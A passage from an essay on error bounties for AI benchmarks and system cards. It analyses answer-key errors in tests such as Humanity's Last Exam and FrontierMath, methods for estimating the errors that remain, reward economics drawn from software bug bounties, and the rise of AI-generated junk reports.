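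The best published model nevertheless matches 98.8% of the labels in the test portion. If 10.5% of those labels are wrong, the model must match at least 89% of the wrong ones, because it differs from only 1.2% of all labels. Someone who checked only the labels where the model differed would miss those errors. The training documents probably contain the same kinds of mistakes, and Larson and Leach found that 35.2% of the test documents had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training portion.

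Larson and Leach also had to define the categories, because the dataset's creators had never published definitions. A bounty on such a test would need definitions first, or finders and adjudicators would argue about what counts as a letter.

### How hard tests collect errors

Authors who want a difficult test often keep only the questions that current models fail. This method keeps hard questions, but it also keeps questions whose recorded answers are wrong, because a model that answers them correctly is marked as failing.

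*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured the effect on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. People have relabelled its 50,000 validation images twice, so the wrong labels are mostly known. Mislabelled images make up 11.1% of the set but 61% of the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in the main analysis got wrong. Only 11% of those 1,892 were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind of image a hard test is meant to contain.

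If a share *π* of all labels is wrong, a share *c* of the wrong labels passes the filter, and a share *f* of all items passes it, then the share of wrong labels among the items that pass is

*θ* = *πc* / *f*

In the ImageNet case, 3.8% of the images passed the filter, including about a fifth of those with wrong labels but less than 2% of those with correct ones. Guo compares such filters to "label-error detectors whose output is kept instead of discarded".

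Careful selection by people can undo much of this. For a test called ImageNet-A, annotators went through pictures that a model had misclassified and picked out clear ones of single objects. Guo estimates that about 10% of the test's labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself.

### The bounty on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of expert knowledge in dozens of subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI collected the questions in 2024. They offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, according to Scale AI. A question went to human review only if several leading models got it wrong or, on multiple-choice questions, did no better than chance. People submitted more than 70,000 questions, and 13,000 reached human review.

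Guo's formula suggests how many errors this could have let in, though Guo measured the effect only on images. If 5% of the submissions had wrong answers and all of these qualified, they would have made up 3,500 of the 13,000, or 27%. Reviewers with graduate degrees then had to find the wrong answers, but the organisers didn't expect them to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*).

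Because of this limit, the organisers asked the public for corrections and began paying for them in early 2025. They wanted reports of major errors in questions or answers, not typos, and gave priority to whoever reported an error first. They did not promise a specific amount. Under the terms, the organisers made every decision on validity, severity and payment, and could revoke a reward "at any time, without notice, for any reason".

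The organisers also disqualified anyone who posted a question or an error publicly. Keeping questions off social media made sense, because a model that trains on a test's questions can score well without having the ability it measures. But the rule also stopped finders from warning people who were already quoting scores from the test. Some of the terms seem to come from a software bounty. One excluded minor issues that "do not substantially impact security", which makes little sense for exam questions.

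The bounty closed on 21 March 2025. Two weeks later the organisers had removed every correctly reported error and finalised the exam at 2,500 questions, according to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*. Models scored about the same on the final version as on the earlier one.

Scale Labs gives neither the number of errors removed nor the amount paid, so readers can't compare the cost per error with that of the OLMo trial or ERROR. The public set shrank from about 2,700 questions to 2,500, but the organisers also removed questions that were easy to look up online and added replacements from a reserve, so the difference doesn't show how many errors finders caught. The organisers had promised to publish a list of reported errors and of those that earned a reward.

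### What the bounty missed

In July 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for scientists, checked the exam's chemistry and biology questions using both AI analysis and human review. The Decoder reported in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* that about 29% of the questions had answers that were wrong or misleading according to published research. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

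Phan and colleagues then ran their own check of the exam's biology, chemistry and health questions, and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. They put the rate for the whole exam at 15.4%. Several experts reviewed each question. If one dissenting expert had been enough to count an answer as disputed, the rate in biology, chemistry and health would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's 29%. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from how many experts have to object, and a bounty's rules would need to set that number before the first report arrives. Phan and colleagues were also judging their own exam, which gave them a reason to prefer the lower figure.

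Even 18% is a lot for an exam that had just been through a bounty. The bounty may have attracted few finders in these subjects, or they may have had little time, since the bounty closed within months of the exam's release. The organisers could also have rejected valid reports. The published information doesn't show which happened.

A larger audit followed in February 2026. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, sorted all 2,500 questions by having outside experts review them, running several AI models eight times on each, and letting their own experts decide. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The repaired and uncertain questions make up nearly three quarters of the exam, but not all of them had wrong answers. Some repairs changed only the written explanation, which doesn't affect scores, and many uncertain questions were in subjects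 where the reviewers lacked the expertise or evidence to decide.

One repaired question was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects it. The task was to say how often the second model accepts the draft when the two models are identical. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because computer chips introduce small numerical differences. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which follows from the formula. An engineer could still defend the original answer as a description of real hardware, so an adjudicator would have to decide whether the question was about theory or practice.

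Models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the repairs, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the problem or the answer had changed. They also did better on these repaired questions than on the exam as a whole. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 52% on them and 43% overall. Perhaps many were fairly easy questions that had passed the original filter only because their recorded answers were wrong. But Zhai and colleagues also used models' answers as evidence when checking and repairing questions, which may have biased some corrections toward the answers models tend to give.

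The audit itself contains mistakes that a finder could report without special access. In six of the seven cases, the overall gain Zhai and colleagues give in the text differs from the one in their table. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the gain is 10.79 points in the text and 11.50 in the table.

The Center for AI Safety maintains a corrected version, HLE-Rolling, which it last updated in September 2026 after a year of internal checks and outside feedback. Scale Labs presents it as a replacement for the original exam once models reach the original's "noise ceiling", the point at which errors in the answer key stop scores from rising. The highest score on its page for the original is 54.8%. If 15.4% of the answers in the key are wrong and the model never matches a wrong one, it solves about 65% of the questions whose listed answers are correct.

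### FrontierMath

The mathematics test FrontierMath had similar errors, although a second mathematician reviewed each problem before Epoch AI accepted it. In an early recheck of 35 problems, reviewers found two wrong answers, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru. They also found six problems with missing assumptions and two with answers that were too easy to guess.

By May 2026, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid but had people check them before it changed any scores. On 12 June, it released a new version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350 (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). The error rate was slightly lower in the hardest tier (19 of 50 problems) than in the easier tiers (128 of 300).

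The early figure of one in 20 and the later figure of 42% probably measure different things. The first covers only wrong answers, while the second covers every problem that Epoch AI corrected or removed. If the ten faults in the early sample were in ten different problems, 29% of that sample was faulty, which is plausible for a sample of 35 from a test with 42% faulty problems. The two wrong answers in the sample are consistent with a wrong-answer rate anywhere from under 1% to about 19% across the whole test, so even the estimate for wrong answers alone was much less certain than "one in 20" suggests.

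Outsiders could not have found most of these errors, even for a bounty, because Epoch AI has published only 12 of the problems. It keeps the rest private so that models can't be trained on them. OpenAI paid for the test's development and has exclusive access to part of it, so a company whose models are scored on the test can see questions that outsiders can't. The conflicting o3-mini scores from early 2025 both came from the uncorrected test.

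### How scores and rankings moved

If wrong answers lower every model's score by the same share, correcting them raises all the scores without changing the models' order. This is roughly what happened on FrontierMath, where scores rose and rankings stayed "broadly similar", according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. In the audit by Zhai and colleagues, all seven models in the results table kept their order. Guo found that correcting labels in the ImageNet part of a test called ImageNet-Hard changed the best model's accuracy by only one point and moved models in the top ten by up to two places.

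Rankings can change much more when the grading treats models differently. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine questions that models had apparently failed on six physics tests. The physicists decided whether each failure was a mistake by the model, a mistake by the grading software, or a fault in the question or recorded answer. On the three tests drawn from existing exercises, only four of 152 apparent failures were mistakes by the model.

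In one PHYBench question, the recorded answer for the tension in a rope was √6*P*/18. GPT-5.6-Sol gave the equivalent answer *P*/(3√6), but the software scored it zero. The table shows Ansari and colleagues' figures for accuracy on four of the tests before and after correction.

| Test | Questions | GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 39.5% → 87.6% | 46.5% → 89.9% |
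| Physics part of Humanity's Last Exam | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 47.0% → 75.7% | 41.0% → 64.9% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 53.5% → 85.2% | 50.5% → 78.1% |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 28.6% → 78.2% | 17.7% → 54.6% |

GPT-5.6-Sol rose from last to first on PHYBench after the physicists dropped faulty questions. But the choice of questions to audit favoured it. On both PHYBench and Humanity's Last Exam, the physicists checked only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, so each question they dropped removed a failure for GPT-5.6-Sol but might have removed a success for another model.

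This selection also affects the size of the increases. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the model's original score of 47.3% on 202 questions means about 95 correct answers, which would be 82% of the 116 questions that were kept. Dropping questions that the model had failed could therefore account for its whole rise to 78.7%. The physicists may well have been right that the dropped questions were faulty, but they didn't look for errors in the questions that the model had passed, where a wrong recorded answer or lenient grading could have made its score too high.

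Auditing answers marked as failures is a reasonable way to check whether a test understates a dangerous ability. To check a claimed refusal rate, auditors need to examine the answers marked as successes, because a harmful reply wrongly counted as a refusal makes the model look safer than it is.

The CritPt result is harder to interpret because the official answers are secret. The physicists worked out their own answers to 56 of the 70 problems. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on these 56 before the physicists reworded any of them, compared with the 32.3% that a benchmarking company had reported for all 70. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of this gap to differences in how the answers were graded. Without seeing the official answers, outsiders can't tell how much of the gap is due to the grading software and how much to errors in those answers.

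### Faults in safety tests, and in audits of them

Tests of hacking ability can also have faulty scoring. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues studied tests in which a model carries out tasks on a computer. One of these, τ-bench, counted empty responses as successes. Another, CVE-Bench, which measures whether AI agents can exploit security flaws in software, overstated their performance. Zhu and colleagues used a checklist for test design to reduce the overstatement by 33%. An overstated hacking score makes a model look more dangerous than it is, so a bounty that paid only for evidence of hidden danger would miss such errors.

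An audit can fail as well. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a check of whether small changes to question format would change the scores on several tests, including TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common falsehoods, and BBQ, which measures social bias. On the multiple-choice versions of both, none of the format changes reached the software that calculated the scores. Readers would have concluded that format didn't matter, when the auditors hadn't tested it.

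The fault was easy to miss because the changes did appear in an older version of the code that prepared the questions. When checked against that version, fewer than 2% of the changes on these two tests had no effect on the question. On CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotypes, five of the six methods for changing questions failed in the same way. The auditors fixed the software and published a log of the faults. A simple precaution is to plant a few known errors before an audit begins and see whether the auditors find them.

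### Estimating the errors that remain

After a search, an operator knows how many errors people found but not how many they missed. Two separate searches of the same test can give an estimate. Suppose Anna finds 30 errors and Ben finds 20, and 12 of these are the same. Ben found 12 of Anna's 30, or 40%. If he was equally likely to find any error, his 20 are about 40% of the total, so the total is

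30 × 20 / 12 = 50

Together they found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 different errors, which leaves about 12 that neither has found. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, then count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from about 40 to 60.

The larger problem is that Anna and Ben may miss the same errors. Suppose a test has 100 errors, half of them obvious and half subtle, and each of them finds 60% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Each finds 35. They have about 18 obvious errors in common and, on average, half a subtle one, so the estimated total is

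35 × 35 / 18.5 ≈ 66

They have found about 51 different errors and would conclude that 15 remain, when about 49 do. Their finds overlap heavily, mainly because both found the obvious errors, and this makes their searches look more thorough than they were.

If the two searches find average shares *p* and *q* of the errors, and *k* is the covariance between an error's chances of being found in each search, the estimate is roughly the true total divided by 1 + *k*/(*pq*). When the same errors are easy to find in both searches, *k* is positive and the estimate is too low. Two searches with the same AI model, or by people with the same training, would probably have this problem. A specialist who solves the questions from scratch and a programmer who checks the grading code would be less likely to miss the same errors. But if they divide the work so that each mostly finds errors the other can't,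 *k* is negative and the estimate is too high.

Most bounties pay only for the first report of each error, which can also distort the estimate. Finders have little reason to report an error they think someone else has already reported, so the overlap looks smaller than it was and the estimate comes out too high. An operator who wants an estimate should record duplicate reports and perhaps pay a little for them, or commission two separate searches before opening the bounty.

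Checking a random sample avoids the need for overlap. If experts thoroughly check 100 randomly chosen questions and find no errors, the error rate is probably below 3%, because a test with 3% wrong answers would yield an error-free sample of 100 only about 5% of the time. This works only if the experts can recognise errors. The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam had five minutes for each solution, so they would often have missed them.

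### When nobody claims the money

An unclaimed reward, like Arslan's €400, is stronger evidence that an answer is right when more people have looked for errors. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being wrong, and a competent finder who checks it has a 30% chance of noticing an error if there is one. The chance that ten finders checking independently would all miss an error is 0.7^10, or about 3%. If all ten report nothing, the probability that the answer is wrong also falls from 50% to about 3%. If nobody checks it, the probability stays at 50%, however large the reward.

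The operator usually sees only the reports, so it can't tell these cases apart. A large prize makes it more likely that someone looked, but ten people who all rely on the same AI model may provide little more evidence than one. An operator could ask finders to log which questions they checked and how long they spent, and pay a small fee for logs that record no errors.

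## Setting rewards, and what they tempt people to do

Anyone who checks documents for money first has to judge whether the search is likely to pay. A finder's expected gain, the average result over many searches of the same kind, is

*G* = *B* + (*p* × *a* × *f* × *R*) − *C*

where *B* is the base fee, *p* is the chance of finding an error, *a* is the chance that the adjudicator accepts it, *f* is the chance of being the first to report it, *R* is the reward and *C* is the cost of the work.

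Suppose a reviewer spends 40 hours on a paper and values each hour at 60 francs, so the work costs 2,400 francs. The operator pays ERROR's top rates, a 1,000-franc fee and a 2,500-franc bonus. The reviewer has a 12.5% chance of finding an error serious enough for the bonus and an 80% chance of getting it accepted, and nobody else is checking the paper. That makes one chance in ten of earning 2,500 francs, which is worth 250 francs on average. With the fee, the reviewer can expect 1,250 francs, or 1,150 less than the work costs. (The hours, hourly rate and chances are illustrative, and ERROR also pays smaller bonuses for smaller errors.)

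| Terms | Base fee | Reward | Expected income | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1,000 | 2,500 | 1,250 | −1,150 |
| Higher fee | 2,150 | 2,500 | 2,400 | 0 |
| Higher reward | 1,000 | 14,000 | 2,400 | 0 |
| Reward split among three finders | 1,000 | 2,500 | 1,083 | −1,317 |
| No fee, one chance in three of being first | 0 | 2,500 | 83 | −2,317 |

The higher fee and the higher reward cost the operator the same on average. With the higher reward, nine reviewers in ten still earn only 1,000 francs for a week's work, whereas with the higher fee, reviewers have little reason to keep looking. Suppose ten more hours of a reviewer's time, worth 600 francs, would raise the chance of earning the reward from 10% to 15%. The extra chance is worth 125 francs if the reward is 2,500 francs, so the reviewer stops, but 700 francs if the reward is 14,000 francs, so the reviewer carries on.

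If three people find the same error, splitting the reward gives each of them a third of the money instead of a one-in-three chance at all of it. The average payout is the same, but finders have less reason to rush out a half-finished report, and the operator learns how many people found the error. However, a finder can cheat by filing the same report under several names. Someone who uses three names and has one honest rival collects three quarters of the reward.

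### Who pays for the failed searches

*Bug Bounties and FOSS*, Ellis and Bollampalli's study of bounties for free and open-source software, compares bounties with penetration tests, in which a company hires specialists to attack its systems. The specialists earn the same whether they find two faults or a dozen, while bounty hunters earn nothing for dead ends, duplicates or reports outside the bounty's scope. Katie Moussouris told Ellis and Bollampalli that this made bounty hunting "the worst gig economy job", since a driver who takes someone to the airport at least gets paid.

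Bounties appeal to operators because they pay only for the errors people find. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the widely used program curl, said in 2024 that its bounty had found more security faults than its professional audits, at a far lower cost. Some of that saving came from not paying people who searched curl's code and found nothing.

Duplicates are common in software bounties. A column from CEPR, a network of economists, analyses reports to the bounty company Bugcrowd from March to May of each year. In 2017 and 2018, Bugcrowd's clients paid for almost half of all valid reports, and the rest were duplicates. That share fell to just over a third in 2019. In spring 2020, when the pandemic gave many people spare time, the number of finders grew much faster than the number of programmes, and only one valid report in six was paid. With no base fee and one chance in three of being first, the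 reviewer in the example would need a reward of 72,000 francs to break even.

Searching also pays less as a bounty ages, because finders take the easy bugs first. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, studied more than five years of data from HackerOne. A programme at the 75th percentile for age received about 2.6 fewer valid reports a month than one at the 25th, a large drop given that the median programme received four. Software companies can slow the decline by adding products to the scope, and every update may bring new bugs. The text of a system card hardly changes after publication, so its supply of easy errors would probably run out sooner.

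### What higher rewards buy

Economists measure the response to a reward by its elasticity, which here is the percentage change in reports for each 1% change in pay. Sridhar and Ng estimated an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 for the median programme, so doubling the reward would bring perhaps 10 to 20% more valid reports. They concluded that hackers work largely for experience, reputation or altruistic reasons. As they acknowledge, they probably underestimated the effect of money because they had no data on how serious each bug was.

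Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) did have that data. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, they studied what happened after Google, where they work, raised its rewards in July 2024. The maximum for bugs in its most sensitive products went from $31,337 to $101,010, while the lowest tier stayed the same. Over the next six months, Google received 55% more bugs of high or critical severity, and its average payment for them rose by 230%. That gives an elasticity of 0.24, close to Sridhar and Ng's estimate.

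Raising rewards was an expensive way for Google to get more reports of serious bugs. Its monthly spending on these bugs rose from about $23,000 to $116,000, while the number reported each month rose from 9.9 to 15.3. If the higher rewards caused the whole increase, each additional bug cost about $17,000. That is more than twice the new average payment, because Google also paid more for the bugs it would have received anyway.

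The response was much stronger among the most valuable reports. Reports that Google's staff marked as exceptional tripled, from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, and bugs in the most sensitive products rose by three a month. Two Google bounties whose rewards hadn't changed showed no similar increase. The numbers are small, and other events could have contributed, but the pattern suggests that money has more effect on where skilled people search than on how many people take part. The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, though a few of them were unusually productive. Existing participants also found more of the most valuable bugs.

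Wang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing professionals, who search for bugs for a living, from people who find one while using a product. The second group needs enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, and paying them more than that changes little. An error bounty would probably attract both groups. A reader who notices that a caption contradicts its table might report it for €50, but someone who can rerun a company's tests has other well-paid work to choose from.

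Google has also paid some established hackers a retainer plus bonuses, much like ERROR's fee and bonus. Jack Cable, a leading HackerOne participant, told Sridhar and Ng that he found this arrangement attractive.

### When payment puts volunteers off

Many people already report errors without pay, and a bounty could discourage them. When Arslan wrote the terms of his own bounty, he refused to pay for errors in his older papers because he worried that a reward might put people off reporting errors for free through the form on his website. He also offered to give the reward to charity if the finder was anonymous.

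Open-source software has a similar mix of paid and unpaid work. Ellis and Bollampalli warn that volunteers may resent newcomers who earn money for one kind of contribution. They also found that 61% of people rewarded by the Internet Bug Bounty, a shared fund for open-source projects, had only one successful report. Some maintainers said people who came for a bounty rarely stayed to do other work. The fund gives the project a share of each reward, which partly makes up for the time its volunteers spend on reports.

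Ayala, Ngo and Garcia (2024), in *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug…*, asked 90 maintainers to rate the difficulties of handling bug bounty reports. They rated worst the pressure to review the reports and hunters who cared mainly about money or about getting a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security faults. These complaints are about paid finders and don't show that unpaid ones left. Testing that would require counting unpaid reports before and after a bounty opened.

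### Rege's plan for 100 papers

Rege argues for checking machine-learning papers without their authors' consent and proposes a full set of rewards. Rege's pilot would cover 100 papers from 2022 to 2024, chosen mainly for their citations and their use in real products.

| What the finder shows | Reward |
|---|---|
| The model's training data contained test questions | About $5,000 |
| Unreported tuning choices reverse the main result | About $10,000 |
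| The central claim fails a faithful replication | About $15,000 |
| Leaked data invalidates the conclusion | About $25,000 |
| The authors made up a comparison result, or it is impossibly strong | About $50,000 |

Rege wants the rewards to reflect how badly each error would mislead someone building on the paper. Three senior researchers would judge each claim, the authors could publish a reply on equal terms, and the organisers would publish even unresolved disputes. He estimates the total cost at $3–5 million, including computing, or $30,000 to $50,000 a paper. By comparison, ERROR's grant comes to 2,500 francs for each of its 100 planned reviews.

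The budget easily covers the rewards. Rege says he finds something wrong in about a third of the papers he reads closely enough to build on. If a third of the 100 papers each led to one payment, the rewards would total $500,000 at $15,000 each, or about $1.7 million at $50,000 each. His estimate rests on personal experience and includes errors that don't affect a paper's main claim, so the actual total could be smaller.

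The individual rewards fit the work less well. Rege writes that a serious check of an expensive paper takes weeks of senior engineering time. If it takes three weeks (120 hours at $100 an hour) and the replication fails one time in five, the finder spends $12,000 worth of time for an average reward of $3,000. Rege argues that AI assistants have cut such work to days. If it takes three days, the time costs $2,400 and the finder gains $600 on average, but only if the panel accepts every valid report and nobody else reports the error first.

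Cheap checks offer finders a much better expected return than long replications. Rege estimates that testing whether a result holds with a different seed, the number that sets the random choices in training, takes about five days on one graphics processor. At $3 an hour, that costs $360. Searching the training data for test questions can also be quick where the data is public. Finders would probably run these checks on every paper they could and skip the long replications.

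Rege could solve this within his own budget by adding a base fee of $12,000 for one thorough check of each paper. The fees would come to $1.2 million. Adding $500,000 for rewards and $5,000 of computing per paper brings the total to $2.2 million, leaving at least $800,000 for the panels and administration. The fee would also guarantee that someone had checked each paper, which matters because Rege would take a lack of reported errors as a sign that the field is in better shape than people fear.

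### Planted errors

A commenter on Gelman's blog post *The ERROR project* asked whether an author could make a mistake on purpose, tip off a friend and split the reward. This would defraud whoever funds the bounty, and readers would meanwhile rely on a statement its author knew was false.

Arslan replied that ERROR's organisers hadn't considered the possibility, but that it seemed very unlikely. An author would have to damage an important paper, wait years for citations and then have an accomplice claim the money. Elson added that ERROR checks only influential papers, so risking a paper's reputation for a few thousand francs "seems like a bad trade at this time". The expected gain would be much smaller than that. If ERROR selected one paper in a thousand, the author's half of the top bonus would be worth 1.25 francs on average. The author would also lose ERROR's 250-franc payment for a paper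 without serious errors, but reputation is surely the stronger deterrent.

Elson's argument is weaker for system cards. Everyone knows before publication that a leading developer's card will be influential, so an employee wouldn't have to wait years or risk it not being chosen. A reward of $50,000 would also be more tempting than ERROR's. The employee wouldn't need to plant an error, since they could tell a friend about an honest mistake a colleague had overlooked.

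An operator could bar staff, recent staff and their associates from claiming rewards, and ask finders to identify themselves and show how they found the error. These rules would also exclude honest insiders who want to stay anonymous, and for some claims those insiders may be the only people who can see the evidence.

An operator can legitimately plant errors if it does so openly. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) proposes adding a fake bug to software and paying whoever finds it. People can't be sure that a real bug exists, but they know the fake one does, so they have more reason to search. In one example, two people may search for a real bug that has a one-half probability of existing. Adding an easy fake bug, without increasing the budget, raises the organiser's expected benefit by about a quarter. The paper shows that one fake bug is enough, and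 that it helps most when the budget is small, or when real bugs are valuable or likely to exist.

The reward for the fake bug works somewhat like a base fee paid only to people who look for errors. It also shows the organiser how many people are searching and which of them to take seriously. The organiser can prove the bug was deliberate by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the altered code beforehand and revealing the code afterwards.

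In an error bounty, the fake mistake would have to go into a separate copy of the data or code, because readers rely on the published card. Honest finders would spend some of their time on a mistake that doesn't matter, and might stop once they had found it. Gersbach and colleagues rule out stopping early by assuming that anyone who searches looks for every bug at once.

### Trivial reports

If a bounty pays for every typo, people will report typos. Moussouris uses the term "beg bounty" for sending low-quality reports to many organisations in the hope that a few will pay. This works because a report takes almost no effort to send. A careless report with a one in a hundred chance of earning a 2,500-franc reward is worth an average of 25 francs to its sender.

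To discourage people from exploiting the rewards, Arslan counts each type of error once, however often it occurs, and limits each person to five items and €760. Typos and missing citations earn at most three beers each. But someone who has found five errors in his work has no financial reason to look for a sixth, even though they may be the best person to find it.

*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) describes stricter rules that bounty companies have added since 2023. Immunefi limits newcomers to one report a day until they earn a reward. Cantina takes a deposit with each report, keeps it if the report is spam and returns it if the finder made an honest mistake. A 50-franc deposit would turn the careless report's 25-franc gain into a loss. If the operator wrongly treated one honest report in twenty as spam, the deposit would cost honest finders only 2.50 francs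 a report on average. However, some people can't spare the deposit or have no easy way to send it.

Proof requirements can also exclude good reports. The security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys and got no reward, because the reviewers wanted proof that would have required a real attack. An error bounty would make a similar mistake if it required a finder to rerun a whole test to show that the developer had added up the results wrongly.

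Oyama and colleagues built a mathematical model of when such rules help a company. In their model, skilled researchers and criminals race to find the same bugs. The rules raise the cost of searching for researchers but not for criminals. In the main example, the number of skilled researchers falls from about 26 to 9. If reading reports costs the company nothing, its total costs rise by 9%, because criminals find more of the bugs first. The rules help only when reports are expensive enough to process, and that threshold is higher for companies with more to lose from an attack.

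Criminals don't compete to find arithmetic errors in a system card, but readers are still worse off if capable finders leave and an important error goes uncorrected. Oyama and colleagues also found that a company that kept adjusting its bounty to suit conditions never gained from the rules in their example, since it could reduce participation by paying less. That favours Arslan's approach of offering almost nothing for trivial errors, provided the operator keeps rewards for serious ones high.

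### Hoarding

A finder may also delay reporting an error to earn more from it. If they expect the reward to double next month, waiting pays more on average unless there is more than a 50% chance that someone else will report the error first. They might also wait for a developer's next system card, hoping to earn a second reward if it uses the same faulty scoring script.

Paying only the first finder discourages waiting, but leaves the others unpaid. Arslan's higher rewards for errors in preprints also discourage it, because a finder who waits for publication earns less. An operator could similarly lower its rewards a few months after a card comes out. But the errors that remain by then are usually harder to find, and a lower reward would drive away the people still looking for them. To stop finders from collecting twice for one faulty script, the operator could pay once for each underlying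 fault. But then nobody would trace the fault into other documents unless the operator paid extra for it.

### Vaguer claims and less data

A developer can make its claims harder to disprove by writing that its model "refuses the great majority" of harmful requests instead of stating a 99% refusal rate, or by keeping the test results to itself. Rege warns that people seeking a bounty would focus on the papers that are easiest to check, which would punish authors for sharing their code and data.

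Simple error counts can make developers look worse for releasing more data. Suppose one developer releases the data behind 100 claims and finders refute five, while another releases the data behind ten and finders refute one. The second developer has fewer known errors but twice the error rate, and the claims it released no data for may be even less reliable. An operator should therefore report how many claims people could check, as well as how many were wrong.

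Another commenter on Gelman's post suggested that bounties might instead encourage authors to share their data. ERROR pays authors who share theirs, which is a small incentive, but a few hundred francs won't persuade an AI company. An operator could choose documents for their influence, whether or not the developer cooperates. It could then pay finders who show that a claim lacks the details needed to check it, much as the OLMo trial paid for omissions. But finders can always ask for one more detail, so the operator would need to adopt a reporting standard, and meeting it would take developers extra work.

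### Important claims that are hard to check

Even in a completely open document, finders will prefer the easy claims. Checking the sums in a table might take two hours, or 120 francs of time. With a one-in-ten chance of 2,500 francs, the finder gains 130 francs on average. Checking whether a developer's testers got the best out of its model might take 200 hours, or 12,000 francs. Even with a 30% chance of success, the reward would have to be 40,000 francs to cover the work. (These figures are also illustrative.)

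Google's experience suggests that a large enough difference in rewards can move people to harder targets. After Google raised its rewards in 2024, a larger share of its reports concerned the most sensitive products and a smaller share concerned the second-lowest tier. But claims that are hard to check are often hard to judge too, so Arslan kept his rewards for errors in them low. An operator that offered 40,000 francs for proof of weak testing could expect long disputes over what counts as weak.

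Paying a fixed fee for the check avoids some of this, since the reviewer is paid whatever the result. But the operator would have to choose the claims in advance and might spend 12,000 francs confirming a correct one. Neither fees nor rewards help with claims about a company's private training records. Without access to those records, *p* is close to zero, so raising *R* barely increases what a reviewer can expect to earn.

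## Judging the reports, and what AI changes

Rewards are only part of an operator's costs, because someone has to judge every report, including the wrong ones. If *R* is the reward, *J* is the cost of judging one report and *s* is the share of reports that are right, then

cost of one accepted error = *R* + *J* / *s*

If one report in fifty is right, adjudicators read fifty for each one they accept. At $100 a report, judging adds $200 to the cost of an accepted error if half the reports are right, and $5,000 if one in fifty is. (The $100 is illustrative here and below.)

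### What AI did to software bounties

The open-source program curl has unusually good records of what share of reports are genuine. Its bounty paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities from 2019 to July 2025, or about $1,100 each, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), a post by curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg. But only about 5% of the reports from the first half of 2025 were genuine, and about 20% were "AI slop", worthless reports that people had generated with AI. If judging each report cost $100, curl would have spent about $2,000 on judging for each genuine vulnerability, nearly twice the average reward.

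The curl project closed the bounty on 1 February 2026. Stenberg's stated reason, in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), was the number of junk reports. By April the junk reports had stopped, and curl was confirming 15 to 16% of reports, about the same share as in 2024. It was receiving twice as many reports as in 2025, and nearly all of them involved AI.

At the new rate, judging costs about $650 per genuine vulnerability instead of $2,000. But if curl received two reports a week in 2025 and four in 2026, its weekly judging cost doubled from $200 to $400, while the number of genuine vulnerabilities rose from one to about six every ten weeks. Better reports also give the maintainers more faults to fix. They were so overloaded that they refused all vulnerability reports in July.

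Ending the reward may have reduced the number of junk reports, but AI models were also improving. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg that they had seen the same trend, which suggests that better models explain much of the improvement. Companies that still paid for reports did worse. Submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and most were false or low-quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Keverenge (2026) writes in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that Google stopped accepting reports on its open-source products in October after a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid. Money probably still attracts people who submit whatever a model produces, though these programmes also differ from curl in other ways.

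HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty, the shared fund for open-source projects, stopped taking new reports on 27 March 2026. In its notice, HackerOne said that AI-assisted research was finding more vulnerabilities, faster, and that the balance between discoveries and projects' capacity to fix them had shifted.

In May, HackerOne cut the fund's reward for a critical vulnerability from $9,250 to $2,257, and for a minor one from $597 to $68, according to Lyons (2026), in *HackerOne takes an axe to its bug bounty rewards*. A spokesperson gave Lyons a different reason for the cut, saying that rewards adjust automatically to sponsors' contributions, and did not directly answer when asked whether AI-written reports had played a part. The link between AI and the cut is therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

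The new rates also applied to reports already filed. One researcher received $297 for a flaw that would have earned $1,843 when he reported it. Another, Jakub Ciolek, warned that serious researchers would treat such changes as a risk or stop taking part. The Node.js project, which had no bounty budget of its own, lost its rewards when the fund paused. It still accepts reports but no longer pays for them, according to *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

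### More findings than people can handle

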